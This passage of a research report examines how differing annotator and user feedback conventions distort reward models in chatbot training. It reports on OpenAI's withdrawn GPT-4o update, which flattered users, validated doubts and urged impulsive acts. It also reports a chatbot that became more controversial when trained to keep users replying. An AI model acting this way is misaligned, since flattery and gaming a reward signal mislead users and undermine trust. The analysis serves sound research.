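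Wu's paper also shows a limit of asking annotators what they meant. Fifty people compared chatbot responses and sometimes had to justify a choice. On 200 occasions, the page showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They objected only 9% of the time, and many wrote reasons that fitted the wrong response. Annotators' explanations are still useful for learning about a general rule, such as what a 3 means to them, but they are weak evidence about why someone made a particular choice.

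### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Developers who know which annotator made each choice can try to correct for differences. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, estimates a reliability β for each annotator together with the rewards. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe it and propose a successor. If P is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that response A wins, Crowd-BT assumes that an annotator chooses A with probability

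β × P + (1 − β) × (1 − P)

If P is 0.88, an annotator with β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with β = 0 chooses A 12% of the time. This is the label-reversal formula with a separate share for each person. An annotator whose choices are consistently reversed is therefore as informative as a perfect one, provided the method detects the reversal. Crowd-BT gets its first estimates of β from test items with known answers.

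Shejole and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need these test items. It multiplies the reward difference by a β between −1 and 1 for each annotator, where a negative value means reversal, and alternates between estimating the rewards and the βs. In their experiments, it outperformed earlier methods and worked well even when many annotators answered randomly or in reverse. However, changing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the predictions the same, so the developer still has to assume that most annotators are not reversed.

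Reliability models also require annotators to judge the same or similar responses, because a model can only identify someone whose choices are reversed by comparing them with other people's. Shejole and colleagues' proof assumes that workers receive items at random, so it doesn't cover users who write their own prompts.

The greater danger is that these models treat a difference in values as a reversed convention. Someone who sincerely disagrees with the majority gets a negative β, and the method then counts each of their choices as a vote for the option they rejected. Shejole and colleagues also describe BARP (2024), which estimates each evaluator's bias for or against a whole group of items. It could correct for annotators who mark down refusals out of habit, but it would make the same correction for annotators who sincerely dislike refusals.

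### Estimating severity

For scores, the oldest corrections come from educational testing, where one examiner may be stricter than another. The many-facet Rasch model separates what examiners think of a piece of work from how strict they are:

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the quality of the work, δ the difficulty of the question, α the examiner's severity and τ the extra difficulty of reaching score k. If Paul's α is 1 higher than Ines's, his odds of giving an answer a 4 instead of a 3 are exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 times hers. The same factor applies to every answer and every step of the scale.

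Estimating severity requires raters to score some of the same items, or at least be linked through other raters who did. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used a dataset in which 11,143 people had rated social media comments for hate speech, with more than 200 people rating each of 70 reference comments. The researchers had language models rate the same comments, which put the models and the people on one scale of severity.

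The models differed from people in severity, and their ratings also depended on which identity group a comment targeted. In a sample of 33 models, more capable ones tended to need stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful. The AI judges used in preference training may therefore have rating habits too. The models agreed well on a question about violence even though the thresholds between its answer options were out of order, so agreement did not guarantee that they were using the scale properly.

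The study did not train a reward model, and its method has two limits that would matter in training one. A single severity figure can describe Paul's lower scores but not pool B's tendency to score near the middle of the scale. The method also removes Paul's severity whatever its cause, so it would correct for higher standards as if they were only a convention.

Raj's method for PRISM can describe a habit like pool B's because it includes a slope for each person. It beats a common correction once someone has given five ratings but does worse with three. The method keeps its estimates for people with few ratings close to the average, which reduces random error but can misrepresent an unusual person. It made predictions worse for 28% of annotators, and Raj warns that people from underrepresented groups could fare worst if they have given few ratings.

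Raj also found that the differences in slope came mainly from values, not from random error in people's ratings. A steep slope may mean that someone cares a lot about the difference between two answers, so flattening it would remove part of their opinion. Still, when Raj trained new policies on PRISM pairs relabeled with the corrected rewards, accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for one language model and 12.9 for another. The gain could come from correcting either conventions or values.

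### Giving each person a reward model

Personalised reward models preserve the differences between annotators. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 example in which the reward depends on features of the response and on information about the annotator. The method assumes that each person's tastes are a mix of a few common patterns. If most people differ mainly in how much they like detail and warmth, a few choices may be enough to estimate a new person's tastes. Annotators don't all have to judge the same responses, but similar people must have judged enough varied ones for the method to find the patterns.

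Training a reward model on annotators who differ works well if they differ in values. If they differ in convention, the model learns the convention as a preference. Suppose most annotators prefer response X to response Y. Mara also prefers X but selects Y because she misreads the form, which produces the same record as Tom, who selects Y because he prefers it.

| Method | Mara, who prefers X | Tom, who prefers Y |
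|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Wrongly counts a vote for Y | Correctly counts a vote for Y |
| Reliability model that allows reversal | Correctly counts a vote for X | Wrongly counts a vote for X |
| Personalised reward model | Wrongly gives Mara responses like Y | Correctly gives Tom responses like Y |

None of the three gets both people right, because nothing in their choices could distinguish them. A developer would need other evidence, such as Mara's choice between a correct sum and an incorrect one.

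Current personalised models also often fail to predict individual choices. Raj cites a 2026 benchmark on which the best reward models reached 75.9% accuracy, and a 2025 study that found a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 between reward models' accuracy and the accuracy of the policies they guided. A correction that improves a reward model's accuracy may therefore do little for the people who use the chatbot.

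### What tests of cultural awareness measure

A reward model can encode a great deal about a culture and still misread annotators who belong to it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of cultural knowledge with 8,576 prompts on ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate response out of four. The best model scored 76.5%, against 25% for guessing, and questions about values were the hardest.

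The benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model, because models that scored higher on it also produced policies that did better on other multilingual cultural tests. But most of the reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on the relevant cultural ideas.

CARB tests reward models' cultural knowledge, not how they handle feedback from annotators. A model might have learned that people in a certain country value modesty and still treat a rating of 3 from that country as equal to a 3 from anywhere else.

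### An experiment that would vary only the convention

No experiment seems to have varied real annotators' feedback convention while holding their values fixed and measured the effect on a language reward model and its policy. ResponseRank came close in simulation, with groups that shared preferences but differed in speed. With real people, the nearest work is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which trained participants to express preferences according to a particular rule and also tried rewording the question. Both methods made people follow the chosen rule more closely, though rewording had a significant effect only in some settings. The tasks involved sequences of actions, not chatbot responses.

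A direct test could randomly assign scoring conventions within one annotator pool, so that the groups would have the same values on average. Everyone would first choose between pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote them. Half would then learn to score responses as Ines does, giving a 5 when nothing needs fixing, and half as Paul does, saving the 5 for exceptional answers. Both groups would score all the responses.

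Because every annotator had scored every response, the researchers could build different training sets from the same judgments. One would use equal numbers of scores from both groups for every response. Another would take scores for long responses mainly from the group that scores like Ines, and scores for short responses mainly from the group that scores like Paul. A reward model trained on the second set should favour length, even though neither group did. The researchers could then train a policy with each reward model and ask new people to compare the policies' responses. They would need about 2,200 independent comparisons to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 53% preference for one policy over the other.

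The same data could be used to compare two corrections. Afsharrad and colleagues' method could keep one reward function for everyone but learn separate thresholds for each group, which would treat the difference between groups as a convention. A personalised model would treat it as a difference in values. The better correction would produce rewards closer to those learned from the original choices.

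A further version could give the two groups opposite rules for skipping responses, to test a true reversal. Assigned rules would show how much damage a known difference in convention can do, but not how often such differences occur. To measure how often they occur, researchers would have to recruit annotators in several countries and give them the same items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that preference datasets also include repeated items, equivalent questions in different wording and a random order of presentation, so that researchers can check whether each answer reflects a stable opinion.

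## User ratings and unrated replies in deployed chatbots

Companies train on chatbot users' ratings even though these users choose their own questions, decide for themselves what a thumbs-up is for, and usually don't press it. Researchers who recruit annotators, by contrast, can show everyone the same responses and explain what a rating of 5 means.

### How few replies get a rating

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a chat assistant that Google's programmers use. Over nine weeks, 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages and pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, or on 0.6% of turns. Meta's users put hearts on about 0.1% of replies. On a public website where an AI system reviews research papers, visitors voted up 1.5% of the system's comments and voted down 1.0% (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026).

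The review site also has a "resolve" button for marking a comment as addressed. Users pressed it on 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down. The paper takes this as a sign that people act on the comments. But users might also press "resolve" to dismiss a bad comment, and the higher rate among comments they had voted down suggests that some did.

The ratings companies receive can misrepresent how satisfied users are. In samples of Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed, 75.7% were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, but they warn that the people who rate are self-selected. At Google, a language model classified the tone of 7% of programmers' messages as negative and 1% as positive. The products differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Nam and colleagues point out that users often have to explain what is wrong to get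 a better answer but seldom need to give praise, which could make messages more negative than ratings.

### Who rates

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 76% had used the thumbs buttons, and just over half of those said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures can be consistent with a rate of 0.6% because the survey deliberately sought people who give feedback, and someone who rates one reply per visit may leave many others unrated. Daily users were more likely to use the buttons than less frequent users.

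Among 78 people who had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason, given by 35%, was that they didn't know about the features. Silence from that 35% contains no information about the replies, so a learner would be wrong to treat it as approval or disapproval.

The survey also comes closest to a public comparison between regions. Region was associated with whether people wrote comments, but Cooper and Zafiroglu report no such association for the thumbs buttons. This is weak evidence that people in different regions rate alike, because most respondents were European, the recruitment platform admitted only fluent English speakers, and the researchers say the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users. The researchers also asked whether people rate replies, not how good a reply has to be before they press thumbs-up.

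No company seems to have published rating rates by country or language, although they would be easy to calculate. At a rate of 0.1%, a million replies in one language would get about 1,000 hearts. If users of another language gave hearts 20% more often, a million replies would get about 1,200, and the difference would be more than four times its standard error. The company would then have to find out whether the replies were better in that language or the users were more generous.

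Groups that rate replies more often also have disproportionate influence. If people in one country receive 10% of a chatbot's replies but rate them three times as often as everyone else, they supply 25% of the ratings.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In spring 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly because of what the model had learned from user ratings. The update, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April, was noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

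OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The ChatGPT update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem.

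For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply's total is 0.4 lower (−1 + 0.3 × 2), so training discourages flattery. At a weight of 0.6, its total is 0.2 higher, so training encourages flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

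OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and the users seemed to like it. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a test that counts thumbs-up will favour the flattering model for the same reason that training did. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and although some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, it released the update because of the positive results from users.

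The incident is good evidence that button data can influence a deployed model. It doesn't show how much the buttons contributed, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI did not report on a version without the thumbs signal.

OpenAI's account doesn't compare countries or languages, so the incident is not evidence of a cultural difference. It may not involve a misread convention either. People who pressed thumbs-up on a flattering reply had probably enjoyed it, so the company would have been right about what the button meant. The mistake was to treat momentary enjoyment as a sign that the reply was good for them. OpenAI's first statement, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), is consistent with this: "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

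Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence of cause and effect. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts: 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the 0.1 version than to the 0 version, and 28% more to the 0.3 version. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone.

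If the starting rate was about 1 heart per 1,000 replies, a 28% increase would bring it to about 1.3. More than 998 replies in 1,000 would still have no heart, but the people who received them got the new tone too. If the people who give hearts have unusual tastes, everyone else also gets the tone those people prefer.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. When the share of replies with hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. This check is useful because it relates a button to what people do outside the rating system, and a company could repeat it for each country. If thumbs-down predicted leaving in one country but not in another, the button might mean different things in the two countries, though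 people may also stay because they have no good alternative.

### Did a GPT model stop speaking Croatian?

*Lost in Translation*, a blog post by the translation company Ciklopea, says that a GPT model "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users had downvoted its output too often. The post calls this "a popular story from the AI community". OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an account of it, so the story remains unsourced.

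If the story were confirmed, and Croatian users really were stricter about equally good replies, it would be a direct example of a misread convention. The annotator pool would be people who write in Croatian, and their convention would be to press thumbs-down more readily than others. The reward model would treat every thumbs-down alike, and the policy would avoid the low scores by changing language, as in the earlier calculation with pools A and B.

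However, the story leaves out whether the reward model attributes low scores to Croatian questions or to Croatian answers. The ratings don't distinguish the two, because people who ask in Croatian normally get answers in Croatian. If the reward model attributes the low scores to the question, every possible reply loses the same number of points and the policy stays the same. If it attributes them to the answer, a reply in English scores higher. Users would probably dislike getting English replies to Croatian questions, but the reward model couldn't learn this until enough users had received and rated such replies.

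The thumbs-down may also have been deserved. Ciklopea describes AI systems that mix Latin and Cyrillic scripts, borrow words and grammar from neighbouring languages and get the tone wrong in South Slavic languages. If the Croatian replies had these faults, users were rating them accurately and nobody misread a convention. Training would still have gone wrong, because the model learned to stop using Croatian instead of learning to write it better.

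OpenAI could test this by asking bilingual annotators to judge samples of Croatian and English replies using the same guidelines. If the annotators found the two sets equally good even though users had given the Croatian replies far more thumbs-down, a difference in convention would be the more likely explanation.

A developer could reduce the risk without knowing the cause. They could subtract each language's average rating before training, which would remove much of the reward for switching languages, and separately require the model to answer in the user's language. Croatian ratings would still help the model distinguish better Croatian replies from worse ones. But if Croatian replies were worse than English ones, the corrected ratings would no longer show it, so the developer would need another way to monitor quality in each language.

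### What the user types next

Because few people press the rating buttons, researchers also look for feedback in users' next messages. Someone has to decide which messages count as approval and which as criticism, and the same rule then applies to every user.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* applied such a rule in an online game with paid crowdworkers. The worker and the model saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the worker had to describe three to five of them for the model to select. After each round of games, a language model read the conversations and labelled each of the model's actions by what the worker typed next. It was told to treat moving on to the next stage, or words such as "good" and "yes", as positive. It was also told to lean towards negative if a message sounded neutral, but this probably applied only to the version with two labels, since the other version had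 a neutral label.

Over six rounds of training on these labels, the best version went from winning 31% of games to 82%. It trained only on actions with positive labels. When the researchers brought back the original model at the end, it won only 33%, so the improvement didn't come from workers learning how to talk to the model.

In the game, a worker's decision to move on was unusually easy to interpret. Workers could win only if the model selected exactly the right shapes, so anyone who noticed a mistake had a strong reason to correct it. A chatbot user who gets a poor answer about history can change the subject without correcting it.

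The researchers checked the labels by asking other workers whether each speaker had seemed satisfied. More than 90% of the positive labels were right, but a positive label also counted as right if the speaker had seemed neutral, so the check wouldn't show whether the rule mistook indifference for approval. The other workers also judged only from the conversation, so they could have made the same mistakes as the labelling model.

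When a language model analysed the messages Google's programmers wrote, it detected a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with the model in 75% of cases. The tone tended to match the thumbs rating, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a clear tone. A method based on tone is likely to miss polite complaints, such as "could you try another approach?", so it would underestimate dissatisfaction in a group that usually complains that way.

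### Informative about users, unreliable for training

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two public collections of conversations. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, while LMSYS comes from a site where people compare and test models. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, most of it negative. In WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages they examined from the fifth turn onward contained feedback.

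This is far more than the 8% at Google, mainly because the definition is broader. Liu and colleagues count rephrasing a request or asking for more detail as negative feedback, even if the message is friendly. Asking for labels on a graph's axis would count as negative feedback under their rule and probably as neutral under Google's, so the measured amount of dissatisfaction depends heavily on the definition.

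Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found people praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Meta's reward model, trained on hearts, had a similar bias against valid refusals.

The researchers then tested whether feedback could improve a model. One method trained the model to produce more replies like the praised ones and fewer like the criticised ones. In the others, a stronger model wrote new replies for the first model to imitate, sometimes after reading the user's criticism. The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B, a small language model, after training on WildChat. The benchmarks are MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex ones.

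| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original replies, labelled as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New replies to randomly chosen messages | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies where the original drew criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written after reading the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Labels of praise and criticism barely changed the MT-Bench score but lowered the WildBench score. Using the content of the criticism gave the best result on short questions and the worst on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests clearly state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Random error alone would not explain why the same feedback helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other.

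### When the user leaves

Researchers disagree about what it means when a user closes the window, the most complete form of silence. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, treated leaving as a sign that the last reply was bad. They used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta put online, to train classifiers that predicted how a user would react. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible replies to each message, and a classifier chose among them.

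The table compares three of these classifiers with the original chatbot. Crowdworkers judged the comparisons, and the second column is the percentage that the new version won minus the percentage it lost. A language model judged how many replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| What counted as a good sign | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
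| The user replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words and sounded joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly without making it better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking people into answering. A long answer was a more useful sign of a good reply, although they acknowledge that it could be a tirade.

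*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) assumes the opposite, that people often end a conversation once they are satisfied, and uses this to explain why it found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages. The data from Google fit this assumption better. Conversations with a negative tone averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones, presumably because programmers kept going until the problem was fixed.

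Both assumptions could be right for different products. People who stop chatting with a social companion may be bored, while people who stop asking about a bug may have fixed it. Research on silence across cultures found little evidence of a true reversal in meaning, but leaving a chatbot may well mean opposite things in different tasks. This could also produce a difference between countries unrelated to manners. If people in one country mostly use a chatbot for company and people in another mostly use it for work, a learner that treats leaving as the same signal in both countries will be wrong about one of the groups.

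### Asking users whether they were dissatisfied

Most of these studies infer what users thought from what they typed. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which ChatGPT users had themselves marked the replies that dissatisfied them, which is the step missing from the Tokyo story. It tested how well different methods could detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message.

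The English data contained 824 messages, and 17.8% of them followed a reply that the user had marked. The researchers scored each method by its precision, the share of flagged messages that followed a marked reply, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Guessing would score 17.8%. The best method that saw only the user's message scored 33.1%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. The best method that saw only ChatGPT's reply scored 32.0%. Users' messages therefore contained some evidence of their dissatisfaction, but much of it was hard to detect.

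Some methods improved when also given the same user's previous message. One that detects unusual messages went from 20.0% to 32.8%. In the paper's example, someone who had asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop followed up with the single word "SHORTER". A one-word message might be normal for one person and a sign of impatience in another, so the person's earlier writing helps to interpret it. ResponseRank relies on the same idea, comparing each annotator's speed only with that annotator's speed at other times.

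Saito and colleagues used only the English conversations in the dataset, which had the most labels, for these results, so the results can't show whether people express dissatisfaction differently in other languages. A similar study in several languages could measure how often dissatisfied people in each language complained, rephrased the request or moved on without comment. A developer could then estimate what moving on means in each language instead of assuming it always means approval.

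## Where the comparison with conversational convention fails

So far, "feedback convention" has meant any regular way a group matches feedback acts to opinions. Philosophers and linguists who study conversation have stricter ideas about conventions and meaning, and annotators' habits often don't fit them. Some of these mismatches make misreading less worrying in preference training than in negotiation, while others make it more worrying.

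### Annotators and drivers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that in 1969 David Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. A coordination problem arises when people can benefit by matching their actions in any of several ways. Drivers, for example, can all keep right or all keep left, and each benefits from using the same side as the others. The table applies Lewis's conditions to drivers and annotators.

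| Lewis's condition | Drivers keeping right | Annotators using a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the regularity | Yes | Usually only a tendency |
| Everyone expects the others to follow it | Yes | Doubtful, as annotators may never see each other's scores |
| Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the outcomes | Yes | Unclear |
| Everyone wants all to conform if nearly all do | Yes, to avoid collisions | Only if something rewards agreement |
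| Another regularity would have worked too | Yes, keeping left | Often, since 1 could be the top score |
| All of this is common knowledge | Yes | No |

Paul gives adequate answers a 3, but not because he expects other people to do the same. He would gain nothing by matching Ines's 5. People from similar backgrounds can share a habit like his without coordinating.

Paul does have a coordination problem with the learner. If he uses 3 for "adequate" and the learner treats it as "poor", his scores don't convey his judgment. But Lewis's conventions last because people notice when they fail to coordinate, as two drivers heading towards each other in the same lane do at once. Annotators usually can't notice. Paul could score a thousand answers without any sign that the learner had misread them.

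Quality checks can create a convention in Lewis's full sense. Suppose a developer pays a bonus whenever an annotator's choice matches that of another annotator picked at random. Someone who prefers response X but expects 80% of the others to choose Y will earn the bonus four times as often by choosing Y. The annotators could all settle on a simple rule, such as picking the longer response. They would then agree with each other very often, even if few of them liked long responses.

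Some philosophers consider Lewis's definition too strict. Wayne Davis argues that fashion conventions don't solve coordination problems, since we don't usually care how other people dress. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language, and argues that they still speak it by convention. An annotator who has only ever thought of 3 as a middling mark is in a similar position.

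The choice of definition affects the remedy for a biased reward but not the mathematics, which requires only that people behave in a regular way. People who want to coordinate have a reason to adopt a new rule once they hear that everyone else will. Those acting from habit don't have that reason, so an announcement may not be enough to change their behavior.

### What annotators mean, and what their scores indicate

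Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, whereas three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rings them by mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains that the first sense, natural meaning, involves some kind of causal relation. In the second sense, somebody intends to produce an effect in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

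The same behaviour can be a symptom or a message. Grice observed that a spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, while a deliberate frown can convey displeasure to someone. An annotator who gives an answer a 4 probably means that it is good. If the same annotator never uses the ends of the scale, that habit is more like a spontaneous frown, because it may indicate caution or schooling but isn't meant to communicate either. A slow choice is usually a symptom too, while a skip could be either.

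A developer should therefore ask annotators what they meant by a skip or a tie, but measure how they use the rating scale by having them score shared examples. Someone who stays near the middle of the scale may not be able to explain why.

Strategic silence is different. A buyer who stays quiet to make the seller nervous is relying on the seller's discomfort, and the plan may fail if the seller recognises the tactic. Grice gave the example of getting a miserly visitor to leave by throwing a pound note out of the window. By his account, throwing the note doesn't mean anything, because the plan doesn't depend on the visitor recognising it.

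Paid annotators don't bargain with the model, so they have less reason than a buyer to use silence this way. They may still skip long responses to save time, and a learner could wrongly infer that they dislike length. Users have more to gain. Someone who wants a more permissive chatbot could press thumbs-down on every refusal, including the justified ones. If a developer treated this as the user's convention, the estimate might become inaccurate as soon as the user changed tactics.

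In 1983, the linguist Jenny Thomas defined cross-cultural pragmatic failure as not understanding "what is meant by what is said", and divided it into two kinds. In pragmalinguistic failure, people give the same words a different force. In one of her examples, a Russian speaker answers "Is it a good restaurant?" with "Of course", translating a Russian expression that can just mean an emphatic yes. An English listener may think this implies the question was stupid. In sociopragmatic failure, people disagree about what behaviour is appropriate, for example how freely one may ask a stranger for a cigarette.

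Pragmalinguistic failure resembles a difference in convention, as when Ines and Paul have the same opinion but express it with different numbers. Sociopragmatic failure resembles a difference in standards, as when two annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should contradict its user. Thomas thought language learners would accept correction of pragmalinguistic failures more easily, because correcting a sociopragmatic failure questions their social judgment.

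### Feedback as a message

Rewards and punishments are communication only if the people who give them expect the learner to interpret them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested this by asking crowdworkers to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Giving a treat for every correct step makes sense if the treat is a message, but it can backfire if the treat is an incentive, because a dog that wants treats can walk back and forth along the path, collecting one for each step forward, and never enter the house.

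In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single steps by 24 dogs, using a slider that ran from a mild shock to "a few delicious treats". They also judged which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would prefer to no feedback at all. By their own judgments, 36 of the 39 created at least one loop that a treat-seeking dog could exploit.

In a later experiment, 180 people trained programs that responded to their feedback. They taught the full task to programs that interpreted feedback as a message, but not to programs that tried to maximise it. When a program exploited the rewards for steps along the path, people didn't cut those rewards any more than when it wasn't exploiting them. According to the study *Punishment*, people also expect punishments that cost the recipient nothing to work as well as costly ones, provided they communicate something. These results support the assumption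 in Loftin and colleagues' dog-training model that feedback is a form of communication.

However, people did not all send the same message. In the first experiment, a cluster of 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. The first group therefore punished the dog for walking backwards along the path, while the second tended to reward it. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. The second group may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to reach the house.

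The workers who responded in opposite ways used the same platform and had read the same instructions, so one annotator pool can contain two conventions. But they were watching a learner and believed they were teaching it. An annotator who compares two texts sees no learner, and a user who presses thumbs-down may be addressing the company, the chatbot or nobody in particular.

A learner can therefore wrongly assume that people are teaching when they are only reacting, or the reverse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares these mistakes using a robot that watches someone walk and has to infer whether people are allowed on the grass. If they are, a "literal" person walks on the grass half the time, while a "pedagogic" person always does, to show the robot that it is allowed. If they aren't, both keep to the pavement.

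Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one-third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A learner makes the same kind of inference from a missing thumbs-up when it assumes that a satisfied user would have pressed it.

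Milli and Dragan prove that a learner does at least as well by wrongly assuming a person is literal as by wrongly assuming the person is teaching. With a literal person, the learner that assumes literal behaviour does at least as well as any other. If the person then starts teaching that learner, the result stays the same or improves. The proof requires the person and the learner to have the same objective, so it doesn't cover strategic silence or work done only for a bonus.

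Data from 60 people playing a simple game with coloured tiles agreed with the theorem. The literal learner did slightly better, though not significantly, with people who knew that someone would learn from their moves. Only 70% of those people behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. For preference training, this suggests giving an unrated reply little weight unless there is evidence that satisfied users normally react.

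### Guidelines, forced choices and personal records

Unlike negotiators, annotators often have a written guideline that defines each score, but they still have to interpret it. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) discusses annotators who decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence adds a small, plausible detail, some annotators accept it as implied, while others apply a stricter criterion and reject it. Suppose the first sentence is "A woman is buying a ticket at the station" and the second is "A woman is going to take a train". Both annotators could say they had followed an instruction to accept whatever the first sentence implies. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that feedback reflects annotators' own perspectives on language even when developers choose specialised groups or provide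 varied examples.

A guideline doesn't necessarily remove silence either. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines the labels three research assistants gave to 1,677 short passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The assistants could choose up to three emotions per passage or an explicit "no emotion" option. One assigned an emotion to 1,593 passages and another to 1,369, but the third did so for only 184 and rarely added a second emotion.

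Öhman and colleagues warn against treating the third assistant's blanks as judgments that the passages contain no emotion. The assistant may have labelled strictly or not engaged much with the task, and it isn't clear from the record which. The researchers call patterns like this "signatures" of disagreement, not causes. Cederborg's experiment with Pac-Man trainers had already shown that announcing a meaning for silence doesn't guarantee better feedback.

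Developers can also prevent silence by requiring a choice, but this records indifference as a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. On several political issues, people asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Adding a "don't know" option can change the results dramatically. Of the 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave identical replies very different scores, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as answers without a real opinion behind them.

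Random choices by indifferent annotators only make the reward gap smaller, but a shared habit can create a gap that reflects no preference. Suppose 60% of annotators see no difference between two responses, and the others are evenly split. If the indifferent annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time, it wins 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 62% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula would turn this into a reward gap of 0.49.

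A learner with a long enough record can also estimate how each person uses the form, which few negotiators could do for a new partner. The learner still can't separate convention from preference without assuming something about one of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that the same annotator may judge differently under different conditions, so the estimates can also go out of date.

Choosing a feedback model by how well it predicts people's behaviour has a further problem. Milli and Dragan found that modelling more accurately how people mix teaching with literal behaviour didn't improve the learner's guesses about people's goals. They also proved that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring what lies behind it. Here is their numerical example, recast as ratings of nine chatbot replies.

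| | Thumbs-up | No rating | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad replies | 0 | 2 | 4 |

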